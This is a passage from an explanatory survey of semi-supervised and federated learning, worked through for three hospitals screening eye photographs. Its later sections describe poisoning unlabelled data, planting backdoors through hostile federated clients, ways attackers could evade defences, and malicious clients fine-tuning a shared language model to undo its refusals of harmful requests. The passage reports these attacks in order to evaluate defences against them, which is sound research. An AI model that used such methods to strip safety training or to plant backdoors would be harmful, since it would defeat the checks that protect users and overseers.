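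Krijthe and Loog (2016), in *The Pessimistic Limits and Possibilities of Margin-based Losses in Semi-supervised Learning*, ask for a stronger guarantee. They call a semi-supervised method safe if its loss on the labelled and unlabelled data together is never higher than that of the label-only classifier, whatever the true labels of the unlabelled data are. Their results cover two-class linear classifiers. The classifier gives each image a score s, positive for "diseased" and negative for "healthy", and the loss depends on the margin m, which is s for a diseased eye and −s for a healthy one.

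If a loss never rises as the margin grows, no safe method can improve on the label-only classifier under any possible labelling of the unlabelled data. One such loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is cross-entropy written in terms of the margin m. The result assumes that the label-only classifier is the unique best fit to the labelled data.

For the proof, suppose unlabelled data lead the method to raise an eye's score from 0.5 to 1. The loss for that eye falls from 0.47 to 0.31 if it is diseased, but rises from 0.97 to 1.31 if it is healthy. Whichever scores the method changes, the unlabelled images could have labels for which no change lowers their loss. The loss on the labelled images must also rise, because the label-only classifier had already minimised it.

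The squared loss, (1 − m)², behaves differently because it also penalises scores that are too high. If an eye's score drops from 3 to 2, the loss falls from 4 to 1 if the eye is diseased, and from 16 to 9 if it is healthy. Krijthe and Loog prove that a safe improvement exists for losses of this shape if every unlabelled image has a score above 1 or below −1 and the total loss is strictly convex (curves upwards in every direction). Slightly shrinking all the classifier's weights would then lower the loss on every unlabelled image and barely raise it on the labelled ones.

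That guarantee is of limited use, because shrinking all the weights doesn't change any diagnosis. Krijthe and Loog accept that an improvement in this loss may not improve classification. The negative result is also limited, since it shows only that harm is possible under some labelling, and real labels are not chosen by an opponent. But it applies to a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy on fixed features from a foundation model. A hospital using that approach needs labelled test data to find out whether the unlabelled photographs helped.

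### Photographs that belong to neither class

The unlabelled pool may also contain classes that are missing from the labelled set, such as eyes with a different disease. In *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model*, He, Dong and colleagues (2025) point out a flaw in the experiments behind the long-held assumption that these unseen classes do harm. The experiments kept the size of the pool fixed, so each added image from an unseen class replaced a useful one. Accuracy might have dropped only because there were fewer useful images.

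He and colleagues kept all the useful images and added the others on top. They used five classes of CIFAR-10 as the task, with 100 labels, and took the added images from the other five. These are average accuracies over three runs:

| | Nothing added | All unseen-class images added |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 61.7% | 61.7% |
| Pseudo-labels alone | 67.7% | 65.4% |
| FixMatch | 61.2% | 36.5% |
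| FlexMatch | 77.0% | 63.8% |
| FreeMatch | 76.0% | 44.0% |
| UASD | 61.8% | 61.8% |

The earlier experiments were flawed, but their conclusion mostly holds for methods that rely on a confidence threshold. The unlabelled data did not harm UASD, which is designed to tolerate unseen classes, but barely improved it.

He and colleagues stress that unseen classes can also help. Adding a smaller number of images from a single class, trucks, raised FixMatch's accuracy from 61.2% to 71.0%, while adding frogs lowered it to 50.4%. The gain is hard to interpret, because FixMatch was slightly less accurate than training on the labelled data alone before these images were added.

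Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *C-Score*, used the same controlled design with 40 labels and all ten CIFAR-10 classes. They mixed as many as 50,000 unrelated images into the 50,000 useful ones. Images from CIFAR-100, which look similar to the useful ones, lowered FlexMatch's accuracy from 79.2% to 64.3% and FixMatch's from 71.3% to 62.5%. With photographs of house numbers, FixMatch's accuracy was 70.5%, and the drop was much smaller than the variation between runs.

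Part of the loss may come from dilution. Each training step used the same number of unlabelled images, so doubling the pool halved how often the network saw a useful one. FlexMatch lost about ten points even when the added images were house numbers, compared with 15 for the similar images. FixMatch lost less than one point with house numbers, so dilution probably explains little of its nine-point loss with the similar images.

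Chen and colleagues argue that accuracy can hide damage inside the network. Their clearest evidence is an index of how unevenly the predictions on unlabelled images spread over the K classes:

index = Σ p̄(c) log[K × p̄(c)]

where p̄(c) is the average probability that the network gives to class c. The index is 0 when the network uses all classes equally. With house numbers in the pool, it rose from 0.14 to 0.55 for FixMatch. But the average includes the house numbers themselves. If a network labelled every useful image perfectly and confidently put all the house numbers in one class, the index would be 0.63. So a high value is a good reason to inspect the pool, but it doesn't prove that the network has become worse at its task.

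The hospitals expect their classes to be split 5% to 95%, so they would compare p̄ with those proportions. They can easily remove photographs that don't show the back of an eye. Photographs of eyes with a similar-looking disease are harder to spot and, judging by these experiments, more likely to do harm.

### Who gains from unlabelled data

Even a clean pool of unlabelled data can help some patients and harm others. In *The Rich Get Richer*, Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021) trained a semi-supervised method called MixMatch on CIFAR-10 and tracked its accuracy on each class. Classes that started with high accuracy, such as automobiles, kept improving. Accuracy on dogs started low and stayed low when each class had 25 labels, and it fell during training when half the classes, including dogs, had only 12 labels each.

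The cause is confirmation bias, which affects some groups more than others. A group the first model classifies well gets mostly correct pseudo-labels, and training on them helps. A group it classifies badly gets many wrong ones, and consistency training then teaches the network to give altered copies of an image the same wrong answer. Zhu and colleagues support this with an error bound that treats pseudo-labels as instance-dependent noise. The bound applies to a model that trains fully on the labelled data and then once on its own pseudo-labels. They regard this as a worst case because repeated relabelling may correct some errors.

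They propose measuring each group's benefit ratio:

benefit ratio = (accuracy with unlabelled data − accuracy with labels only) / (accuracy if all data had labels − accuracy with labels only)

The same benefit ratio works for detection rates. Suppose unlabelled photographs raise detection at one hospital from 80% to 88%, and labelling everything would raise it to 90%. The ratio there is 0.8. At another hospital, unlabelled photographs lower detection from 60% to 57%, and full labelling would raise it to 85%, so the ratio is −0.12. If both hospitals have the same number of diseased eyes, average detection still rises from 70% to 72.5%.

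The hospitals can't calculate the denominator without labelling everything, but a negative numerator is enough to show that a group has lost out, as long as the group has enough test labels to rule out chance. Zhu and colleagues discuss balancing the data and collecting more labels as remedies. It makes sense for the hospitals to collect their next labels from the group with the lowest detection rate.

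### Deliberately poisoned photographs

So far, all the errors have been accidental. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, considers an attacker who can add images to the unlabelled pool, for instance by posting them on a website the developer collects data from. The attacker can't change any labels or interfere with training, but knows the training method and at least one labelled example. The attacker's goal is to make the trained model give one particular image a chosen wrong label.

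The attacks succeeded 67% of the time when poisoned images made up 0.1% of the pool, and 91% of the time at 0.5%. These averages cover three image datasets and three semi-supervised methods, with eight attempts for each combination. In a pool of 58,000 photographs, 0.1% is 58 images. Accuracy on ordinary test images did not change, so a normal evaluation would miss the attack. The more accurate methods were easier to attack, probably because they learn more from the unlabelled data. A hospital that uses only photographs from its own cameras is much less exposed than a developer who downloads images from the internet.

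*Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence against backdoors planted in unlabelled data, a different threat from the one Carlini studied. The defence blurs the images slightly, begins training by teaching the network which classes an image does *not* belong to, and later blends unlabelled images with labelled ones. Across several attacks, it cut the attacks' average success rate from 84.7% to 1.8%.

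The defence can reduce accuracy on clean images, although Wang and colleagues state in their summary that it does not. In one of their CIFAR-100 tests with FixMatch, accuracy fell from 71.1% to 65.4%. The blurring also relies on triggers looking like fine, repetitive noise, as the most successful known ones do, so an attacker might get around it with a different pattern. In eye photographs, blurring could erase the tiny bulges that mark early cases.

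## Training across sites that cannot share data

Each of the three hospitals has few labelled photographs of diseased eyes, and privacy rules stop them from pooling their photographs. Federated learning lets them train one model anyway, but it adds a new source of error and makes bad labels harder to find.

### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated averaging with phones in mind, but it works the same way for hospitals. Suppose the three hold 1,000, 600 and 400 of the 2,000 labelled photographs. One round has four steps:

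1. The server sends the current parameters to every hospital. (With thousands of phones, it would pick a random few.)
2. Each hospital splits its photographs into small batches and updates its copy of the model after each batch. With batches of 10 and five passes through the data, the hospitals make 500, 300 and 200 updates.
3. Each hospital sends back its new parameters.
4. The server averages them, giving more weight to hospitals with more examples.

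The average is

w_new = Σ (n_k / n) w_k

where w_k is the model from hospital k, n_k is its number of examples and n is the total. If one parameter comes back as 0.30, 0.40 and 0.10, its new value is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.29.

Averaging parameters works only because every hospital starts the round from the same model. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit classifiers on separate sets of 600 images. Averaging two networks with different random starting points produced a bad model, but when the two shared a starting point, their average had a lower loss on the full training set than either network.

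If each hospital made a single update using all its examples, the average would equal one step of ordinary training on the pooled data. But every step would then require a round of communication, and making more updates locally can reduce the number of rounds. In one test on MNIST with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round, the model needed 626 rounds to reach 99% accuracy with one local update per round and 20 rounds with 300 local updates. When most clients held only two of the ten digits, the reduction was smaller, from 483 rounds to 229.

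Uneven data does not always slow training. McMahan and colleagues also trained a model to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays, with each speaking role as a client. It reached the target accuracy in 41 rounds, compared with 192 when they spread the lines evenly. They suspect roles with a lot of text made local training especially useful.

### Client drift

Local training moves each client's model towards one that suits its own data, and the average of those models may not suit the combined data. *SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2019) calls this client drift.

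A model with a single parameter w is enough to show it. Suppose two hospitals of equal size have the losses

F₁(w) = w²/2 and F₂(w) = 5(w − 1)²

The first hospital's best value is 0 and the second's is 1. The combined loss is lowest where the two slopes cancel, w + 10(w − 1) = 0, which gives w = 10/11, or about 0.91. This is close to 1 because the second hospital's slope rises ten times as fast. But if each hospital trains until its own loss is lowest, they send back 0 and 1, and the server averages them to 0.5. The average loss there is 0.69, about three times the 0.23 at the joint optimum. Further rounds don't help, because each hospital returns to the same value wherever it starts.

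Less local training reduces the drift. With a step size of 0.05, the shared model settles at 0.91 if the hospitals take one step per round, at 0.81 if they take five and at 0.71 if they take ten. In all three cases the parameter stops changing, so nothing in a training log would look wrong. The hospitals can test for drift by repeating the last part of training with fewer local steps and checking whether the model improves.

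### FedProx

Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, add a penalty for moving away from the shared model w_t that the server sent out:

local loss = F_k(w) + (μ/2)‖w − w_t‖²

The larger μ is, the closer each hospital stays to the shared model. If both hospitals in the example fully minimise this new loss in every round, the results are:

| μ | Shared model settles at | Rounds to get 99% of the way there |
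|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 14 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 90 |

FedProx reduces drift but doesn't eliminate it, and it needs more rounds. The right μ depends on the data. *Federated Learning for the Design of Parametric Insurance Indices* (2026) finds that stable training requires μ to be proportional to the largest curvature of any client's loss, so one unusual client can slow training for every client.

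FedProx also uses slow devices' unfinished work, which federated averaging often discards. Li and colleagues report that FedProx raised accuracy by 22 percentage points on average when clients differed greatly. Part of that gain may come from using this unfinished work.

### SCAFFOLD

Karimireddy and colleagues correct the direction of each local step instead of limiting its length:

w ← w − η(g_k − c_k + c)

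Here η is the step size, g_k is the hospital's gradient, c_k is an estimate of that gradient from the previous round, and c is the average of these estimates over all hospitals. At the joint optimum of 10/11, the first hospital's gradient is 0.91 and the second's is −0.91. Once the estimates match these values, both corrected gradients are zero at 10/11, so the two hospitals agree on the answer however long they train.

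This requires sending a second set of numbers as large as the model, which roughly doubles the traffic. Each client also has to store its c_k between rounds. Three hospitals can easily do that, but a phone may take part only once, in which case it would never use the stored value.

Karimireddy and colleagues compared the methods by dividing a set of handwritten characters among 100 clients and counting the rounds a linear classifier needed to reach 50% accuracy. In the "sorted" columns, each client's data come from only a few classes. In the "10% mixed" columns, a tenth of each client's data is a random sample of the whole set.

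| | Sorted, 1 local pass | Sorted, 20 passes | 10% mixed, 1 pass | 10% mixed, 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 258 | over 1,000 | 74 | 18 |
| FedProx | over 1,000 | over 1,000 | 979 | 916 |
| SCAFFOLD | 77 | 266 | 62 | 11 |

SCAFFOLD performed best in every comparison, but mixing a tenth of the data had a larger effect than the choice between SCAFFOLD and federated averaging. FedProx did badly partly because μ was fixed at 1, and tuning could improve its results, according to the paper. With a small neural network on the sorted data, SCAFFOLD was modestly more accurate than federated averaging, reaching 80.1% after 1,000 rounds compared with 78.7%.

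Federated averaging with few local steps is a sensible starting point for three hospitals with similar patients. If the drift test shows a problem, switching to SCAFFOLD is worth the extra network traffic.

### A model for each hospital

Personalisation lets each hospital have its own model. The simplest method is for each hospital to fine-tune the shared model on its own photographs. In the two-hospital example, the personalised models would be 0 and 1, and both losses would be zero. A hospital with few examples can add a penalty, like the one in FedProx, that keeps its model close to the shared one. *FedPBS* (2026) includes such a penalty in its method for personalised training.

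The drawback is that each personalised model again depends on one hospital's data. If the labels are split equally, each hospital has about 33 truly diseased eyes for both fine-tuning and testing. A hospital that joins later has no personalised model.

A personalised model can also learn its hospital's mistakes. If the doctors at one site routinely record early disease as "healthy", fine-tuning on their labels trains the model to do the same, and its score on that site's test labels goes up. The hospital would conclude that personalisation had worked, unless outside experts had checked the test labels.

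### Sending only part of a model

Sending a large model back and forth every round means transferring a lot of data. *Federated Large Language Models* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how clients can instead exchange a small number of added parameters. With LoRA, the change to a large weight matrix is the product BA of two thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and thin matrices of width 8, each hospital sends 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

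Averaging causes a small problem here too. Suppose B and A are single numbers and the change is their product. One hospital sends B = 2 and A = 1, and the other sends B = 1 and A = 2, so each hospital's change is 2. If the server averages B and A separately, it gets 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 instead of 2.

### Clients with wrong labels

Federated averaging weights each hospital's contribution by how many labels it has, whether or not they are right. *Federated learning with noisy labels* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews about 50 attempts to deal with this problem. The server receives only parameters and cannot inspect the photographs, so each hospital must audit its own labels, with fewer examples to learn from than a central auditor would have.

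Noise rates also differ from site to site, so a rule based on the average rate can be wrong for every site. Suppose the three hospitals have about 667 labels each, of which 2%, 10% and 30% are wrong. The overall noise rate is 14%. If every hospital discards the 14% of its examples with the highest loss, the first loses at least 80 correct labels, possibly including those for all its diseased eyes, and the third keeps at least 107 wrong ones.

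Some methods estimate label noise separately at each site. FedCorr fits two overlapping curves to each site's losses, much as DivideMix does for a single dataset. Dong and colleagues point out that these fits are unreliable when a site has little data. To address this, FedDiv combines the curves from all sites into a shared filter, so the sites exchange a summary of their losses but no photographs.

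Any method that relies on losses can confuse a hospital with unusual patients with one that has bad labels. Suppose the shared model gives the true class a probability of 0.9 for every ordinary photograph. At an ordinary hospital with one label in ten flipped, 90% of examples have a loss of 0.11 and 10% have a loss of 2.30. A specialist clinic whose labels are all correct would have the same losses if one photograph in ten showed a rare form of the disease and the model gave "diseased" a probability of only 0.1 for those photographs. Looking at each class separately hardly helps, because the high losses at both sites fall mostly on photographs labelled "diseased".

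If the server gives less weight to both sites, it loses the only examples of the rare form. Some methods, such as ClipFL, test each client's model on a clean validation set and exclude clients that keep doing badly. But a validation set of ordinary patients would put the specialist clinic at a disadvantage, and Dong and colleagues note that clean validation data is often unavailable.

An expert could settle the question by re-reading 20 of the high-loss photographs at each site. In this example, all 20 labels would be wrong at the first site and right at the second. The expert should come from another hospital, since local doctors may share the habit that caused the errors. The expert can work on each site's computers so that no photograph leaves.

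A bad client's influence need not match its share of the data, either. In *Investigating Social Bias Propagation in Federated Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues had three clients fine-tune a language model together and measured how far its preference for stereotyped sentences was from neutral. For LLaMA 3 with federated averaging, the score was 18.2 when all three clients had clean data, 21.1 when one had biased data and 20.3 when all three did. FedProx often produced the most biased models, so limiting drift does not protect against bad data.

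### Clients with few labels

Federated semi-supervised learning often assumes that the server has a small labelled set and that the clients have only unlabelled data. Most methods also assume that the server's labels are correct. FedCR, one of the methods in Dong and colleagues' review, does not assume this. It trains the server's model with generalised cross-entropy, the noise-tolerant loss described earlier, and adds a consistency term.

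The clients' pseudo-labels get worse when disease is more common at some sites than at others. Suppose a shared model, trained mostly where 5% of patients have the disease, gives an eye an 84% chance of being diseased. At a clinic where 20% have it, the right figure is 96%, so a clinic that only accepts pseudo-labels above 95% would wrongly discard this one. The clinic can correct this by multiplying the model's odds of disease by 4.75, the ratio of its own odds (1 to 4) to those in the training data (1 to 19). This requires a good estimate of how common the disease is at each site.

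Averaging doesn't remove pseudo-label errors that the sites share. If the shared model misses a certain kind of diseased eye, all three hospitals label such eyes "healthy" and train on them, so the averaged model makes the same mistake. Hospitals could reduce this risk by using several different models to assign the pseudo-labels, as in the ensemble described earlier.

### EXAM

The EXAM study tested federated learning at 20 institutions, most of them hospitals, during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients*, Flores, Dayan and colleagues (2021) trained a model that used a patient's chest X-ray, vital signs and laboratory results to predict how much oxygen support the patient would need within 24 or 72 hours. Together, the sites prepared 16,148 cases.

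The labels came from treatment records. Patients who needed no extra oxygen were labelled 0, those on a mechanical ventilator 0.75, and those who died 1. Assigning these labels takes less judgement than reading an image, but they still depend on local practice. For example, a hospital short of ventilators would record fewer patients as needing one.

The shared model's average AUC was above 0.92. For the 24-hour prediction, that was 16% better than the sites' own models on their own patients, and 38% better than those models on all the sites' patients. If these are relative gains, the local models averaged about 0.79 on their own patients and 0.67 across all sites. A model trained at one hospital therefore performed much worse on other hospitals' patients, even though the task was the same. Small sites and sites with mainly mild cases gained most from the shared model.

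A later study suggests that large hospitals should expect smaller gains from federated training. Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025), in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, used records of 17,022 patients from 21 Brazilian hospitals. Federated training raised the average AUC by 0.060 for a small neural network but only 0.002 for logistic regression, a simple linear model. The substantial gains were mostly in hospitals with fewer than 500 patients.

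### The brain-tumour federation

Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022), in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, trained a model to outline glioblastoma, a rare and aggressive brain tumour, on MRI scans. The data came from 6,314 patients at 71 sites, but only 49 of the sites trained the model on their own computers. Another 16 had contributed to a public dataset that the organisers pooled, and the remaining six served only for testing.

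The measure was the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two volumes. A score of 1 is a perfect match. A starting model trained on the public data scored 0.62 for the tumour core, the part relevant to surgery. The final model improved on this by 33% at the sites that took part in training and by 27% on patients from the six test sites. For the whole tumour, both gains were 16%. (The paper's abstract gives 23%.)

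The starting model is a weak comparison because its dataset had only 231 patients. An intermediate federated model, from 35 sites and 2,471 patients, was not significantly worse than the final one on the shared test set. Pati and colleagues think the intermediate model was already as close to the reference outlines as experts are to one another. A combination of four models that the largest sites had each trained alone, starting from the public model, was also not significantly worse than the final model on that test set. For a group of large hospitals, exchanging finished models once and combining their predictions might therefore do as well as months of joint training.

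The project also included a site with bad labels. Scores at Site 48 stayed unusually low throughout training, and a small sample that the site shared revealed wrong outlines. With only 46 patients, the site had no visible effect on the shared model. But the organisers found the problem only after training had ended, and nobody knows how much better the model would have been without such errors. Pati and colleagues recommend automatic alerts when a site's score is much lower than expected. An alert doesn't show whether the labels or the patients are unusual, so someone still has to look at the scans.

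Much of the work was administrative. The organisers had to satisfy each site's security officers, test network connections and teach everyone the same rules for outlining tumours. In a survey afterwards, 96% of the sites that trained the model called the written instructions for preparing data essential.

### From studies to everyday use

Federated averaging was originally developed for phones, and Google has since used federated learning in its phone keyboard, Gboard. Typing suits the method because the next word a person types serves as the label, so nobody has to add one. The method can also draw on millions of phones, so losing any one of them hardly matters. McMahan and colleagues simulated the task with ten million social media posts from more than 500,000 authors. Federated averaging reached the target accuracy in 35 rounds, compared with 820 when using one update per round.

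Medicine has none of these advantages and has fewer real federations. In 2022, Pati and colleagues compared their tumour project with only two earlier real-world medical studies, EXAM and a study with five sites. Both EXAM and the tumour project ended by releasing a model publicly. Flores and colleagues describe further validation as the next step before clinical use. EXAM and the tumour project are evidence that joint training is feasible and can improve accuracy, but neither measured whether patients did better.

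### Pooling, federating or training alone

Hospitals that can lawfully pool their data usually should. Pooling removes client drift, lets one team inspect every label and compare sites directly, and is unlikely to reduce accuracy. *Real-world federated learning for brain imaging scientists* reports that central and federated training give comparable results in ideal conditions, and argues that the main benefit of federated learning is that it works when central training is impossible. Keeping data on site does not by itself make training private or secure, because updates can leak information and a hostile client can send harmful ones.

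Pooling only part of the data may help. If some patients consent to sharing, or a public dataset exists, every hospital can train on the same few hundred photographs alongside its own. In the handwriting experiment above, mixing a tenth of the data cut the number of rounds federated averaging needed from more than 1,000 to 18.

Training alone makes sense for a large hospital whose patients or cameras differ from everyone else's, or whose partners have much worse labels. It is also a sensible default for simple models, given the Brazilian results. Even a hospital that joins the federation should train a local model, so that it can check whether joining helped.

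Each site needs its own comparison, because an average can hide a hospital that gained nothing. In *Collaborative assessment of the risk of postoperative progression*, a study of lung cancer at four centres, the federated model had an average AUC of 0.923, against 0.696 for a traditional clinical model. The difference was statistically significant at three centres and narrowly missed significance at the fourth (p = 0.052).

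For the eye hospitals, a useful report would use test labels checked by experts. For each site, it would list the number of diseased eyes tested, along with the detection rate and false alarms of both the shared model and the local one.

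## Guarding federated training against attacks and leaks

The organisers of federated training must protect the model from hostile clients and protect patients from anyone who sees the updates. These duties conflict because the easiest way to catch a hostile client is to inspect its update, and the main privacy tools hide individual updates.

### Averages that one client cannot ruin

Suppose five hospitals propose changes to the same parameter: 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and −20, the last of which comes from an attacker. The mean is −3.16, so plain averaging moves the parameter in the wrong direction even though the other four hospitals agree. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) distinguishes between data poisoning, where the attacker corrupts a client's training data and then trains normally, and model poisoning, where the attacker writes the update directly.

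Robust aggregation replaces the mean with a rule that limits the effect of outliers. The median of the five values is 1.0. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which also gives 1.0. Both rules treat each parameter separately.

Krum instead picks one client's whole update. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to its nearest neighbours, then keeps the update with the lowest total. With five clients and one expected attacker, it uses the two nearest neighbours. Here −20 gets a total of about 878, while 1.0 and 1.1 tie at 0.02, so the server can keep either of them.

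With these honest values, the median stays between 1.0 and 1.1 whatever number an attacker sends. But suppose the four honest hospitals had very different patients and sent 0.1, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.1. Their average is still 1.05, but the attacker can now put the median anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5 by sending a number that looks ordinary.

Heterogeneous data can also lead the server to discount an honest hospital. If the fifth hospital is the specialist clinic described earlier and it sends 5, the median is 1.1 and the clinic has almost no influence. The server can't distinguish an unusual hospital from an attacker from the numbers alone.

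Robust rules also need more clients than the three eye hospitals provide. Krum's guarantee requires at least five clients to tolerate one attacker. A median tolerates one attacker among three clients, but it uses only one hospital's value for each parameter.

### Backdoors in the shared model

A model with a backdoor can still do well on ordinary test images, so researchers also report the attack success rate, the share of inputs with the trigger to which the model gives the attacker's chosen label.

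Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026), in *FedSurrogate*, simulated 20 clients with heterogeneous data, four of them malicious. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, averaged over three attacks:

| | Ordinary accuracy | Attack success | Honest clients wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 90.1% | 81.9% | none |
| AlignIns | 87.6% | 60.7% | 41.5% |
| Snowball | 54.9% | 5.1% | 87.6% |
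| FLAME | 83.3% | 1.8% | 31.9% |
| FedSurrogate | 87.7% | 1.8% | 7.5% |

FLAME, which groups similar updates and treats the rest as suspicious, stopped the attacks but flagged about five of the 16 honest clients. Snowball flagged 14 of them, and discarding so much honest data left the resulting model nearly useless.

Backdoors tend to affect only a few layers of a network, so FedSurrogate looks for the layers where the clients' updates differ most in direction. It groups the clients using only those layers and treats the largest group as trusted. A second check, which builds up over several rounds, looks for attackers in the trusted group and honest clients outside it. For each client still considered malicious, the server keeps most of the update but replaces the suspicious layers with those of the most similar trusted client.

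Across four image datasets, FedSurrogate wrongly flagged between 1.1% and 9.1% of honest clients. FLAME, the nearest defence of comparable effectiveness, wrongly flagged 31% to 32%. Both methods rely on most clients being honest. If two hospitals in a federation of three were compromised, they would form the largest group, and the server would treat the honest hospital as the attacker.

### Do the defences hold up in independent tests?

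Defences usually look best in the papers that introduce them. *BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) compared 13 defences in a harder setting with no central server, where each client averages its model with those of its neighbours. Three of the 20 clients were malicious. The strongest attack beat every defence on CIFAR-10, with a success rate of at least 68% on the worst-affected honest client.

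These results may be too pessimistic for the eye hospitals, which have a server. Without one, each client receives only its neighbours' updates, which makes an odd one harder to recognise, and the client's own model may already contain the backdoor it is checking for. When Bouchiha and colleagues ran a weaker attack with a central server, on data from phone motion sensors, three defences kept the attack's success rate to about 16% to 21%. Three others preserved accuracy but let the success rate rise as high as 84%.

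In *When Does Trust Help?*, Tusar and Sazid (2026) tested defences in which the server compares each client's model or update with one trained on a small trusted dataset. Ten clients, two of them malicious in the main tests, trained a model to detect attacks on computer networks. No information from the test data entered training, and the trusted data did not overlap with the clients' data. The defences used no information about the trigger.

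Under these conditions, no defence stopped a strong trigger (one that changes the input a lot). On two of the three datasets, attack success stayed above 90% with every defence in the main comparison. On the third, it fell from 99.9% to between 40% and 59%, which still leaves a working backdoor. Weak triggers were easier to defend against. RepGuard, Tusar and Sazid's own defence, reduced the weakest trigger's success from 40% to 10%.

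They also measured how much it helps to know the trigger in advance. In one test, 49% of attacks succeeded against RepGuard. When the server could check each client's model using the attacker's exact trigger, 12% succeeded. Earlier evaluations that gave the defence the trigger therefore made it look much stronger than it would be in practice, where only the attacker knows the trigger.

### Does heterogeneous data help the attacker?

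Experiments have given conflicting results on whether attacks succeed more often when clients have different data. Bouchiha and colleagues found that all three of their main attacks did. In *FedLSG*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for undefended networks trained on graphs (data about items and the links between them). In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models without a defence and also measured lower success when clients' data differed, although they describe the opposite trend in their text.

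| Attack success | Similar data | Heterogeneous data |
|---|---|---|
| Bouchiha and colleagues, strongest attack, average of 13 defences | 57% | 74% |
| Chen and colleagues, no defence | 66% | 56% |
| Zhou and colleagues, no defence, one dataset | 99.8% | 95.2% |
| Zhou and colleagues, with their defence, same dataset | 8.8% | 42.3% |
| Tusar and Sazid, with RepGuard | 94% | 48% |

(Zhou and colleagues give 32.3% instead of 42.3% elsewhere in the same paper, but the direction is the same.)

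Most of the disagreement disappears if the attack and the defence are considered separately. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a poisoned update influences clients more easily when their data is similar, so diversity hinders the attacker when there is no defence. But it also makes honest updates harder to tell from malicious ones. In the tests without a server, a version of Krum held the strongest attack on traffic signs to 5% when clients had similar data, but to 84% when they did not.

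RepGuard was the only defended case that diversity did not hurt, possibly because it compares clients with a model trained on trusted data instead of relying only on how much they resemble one another. The evidence is weak because RepGuard's results varied widely between repeated runs. A similar defence, FLTrust, improved only from 98% to 86%.

The hospitals should test any defence on data divided the way theirs is. They should include a specialist clinic among the simulated honest clients and report how often the defence excludes it.

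### When clients fine-tune a language model

Companies or hospitals might also want to fine-tune a language model together. Developers train such models to refuse dangerous requests, and a malicious client can undo this without any hidden trigger. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, simulated ten clients, three of which trained on examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, repeated the attack on a newer model. The table shows the share of answers to harmful requests that an automated judge rated safe, for one combination of datasets:

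| | Ye and colleagues, Llama 2 | Tao and colleagues, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No malicious clients | 66.2% | 75.8% |
| Three malicious clients, plain averaging | 26.0% | 14.8% |
| Best existing defence tested | 27.9% | 20.6% |
| New defence | 84.2% | 77.1% |

In Ye and colleagues' experiment, the model scored 4.14 on a ten-point helpfulness test with the attack and 4.19 without it, so a developer who tested only helpfulness would not notice anything wrong.

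Robust aggregation did little in either study. Ye and colleagues argue that the malicious updates don't stand out because learning to answer a harmful request in detail resembles learning to answer an ordinary one. Random sampling probably made it worse. Three of the ten clients were attackers, and only three clients were sampled each round, so attackers would be the majority in about 18% of rounds. A median can't help in those rounds.

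Ye and colleagues propose repairing the model after the last round of training. The server fine-tunes it on 1,000 examples that include ordinary requests with helpful answers and harmful requests with refusals. The 84.2% in the table comes from examples written by a separate language model. When the attacked model wrote its own examples, the figure was 72.9%, and helpfulness fell to 3.73. The repaired model can score higher than the one that was never attacked because the repair adds safety training. The attack had no trigger, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a repair would also remove a backdoor.

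Tao and colleagues try to detect the attackers during training. Their probe is a simple classifier that estimates the probability that a client is malicious from how that client has changed the model's first layer. The server then gives suspicious clients less weight, and skips the round if nearly all clients look suspicious. The 77.1% comes from a version in which each client also trains a second set of added parameters that only the probe uses.

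The two studies seem to disagree about whether malicious updates are recognisable. Ye and colleagues compared the overall direction of the updates and found no separate groups, while Tao and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled examples of malicious and benign updates. The classifier could detect a difference confined to a few directions even if the overall comparison missed it. But it needs examples of malicious updates in advance, and its training data came from the same collections as the attacks, so a new kind of harmful data might get past it. It also requires every client to start from the same random values that were used in its training, and each base model needs its own classifier.

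Chen and colleagues instead detect backdoor attacks on language models by looking for clients whose updates are too similar. Malicious clients share a goal, so their updates vary less than those of honest clients, which have different data. In tests with up to four malicious clients out of ten, their method caught 95.5% of the attackers and wrongly flagged 2.3% of honest clients. FLAME caught 16% and wrongly flagged 49.5%, so most of the clients it removed were honest.

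Attackers who know about this check could evade it by making their updates less alike. It may also miss a lone attacker, who has no accomplices sending similar updates, and it could mistake honest hospitals for attackers if several had nearly identical patients.

### What an update can reveal

The simplest example of a leak is a linear classifier that computes its score from the pixels as w·x + b. If the network predicts probability g for a photograph with label y, the gradients are

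gradient for each weight = (g − y) × pixel value

gradient for b = g − y

Anyone who sees both gradients can divide the first by the second to get the pixel's value. For a diseased eye with g = 0.1 and a pixel value of 0.5, the gradients are −0.45 and −0.9, and their ratio is 0.5. Doing this for every weight recovers the whole photograph.

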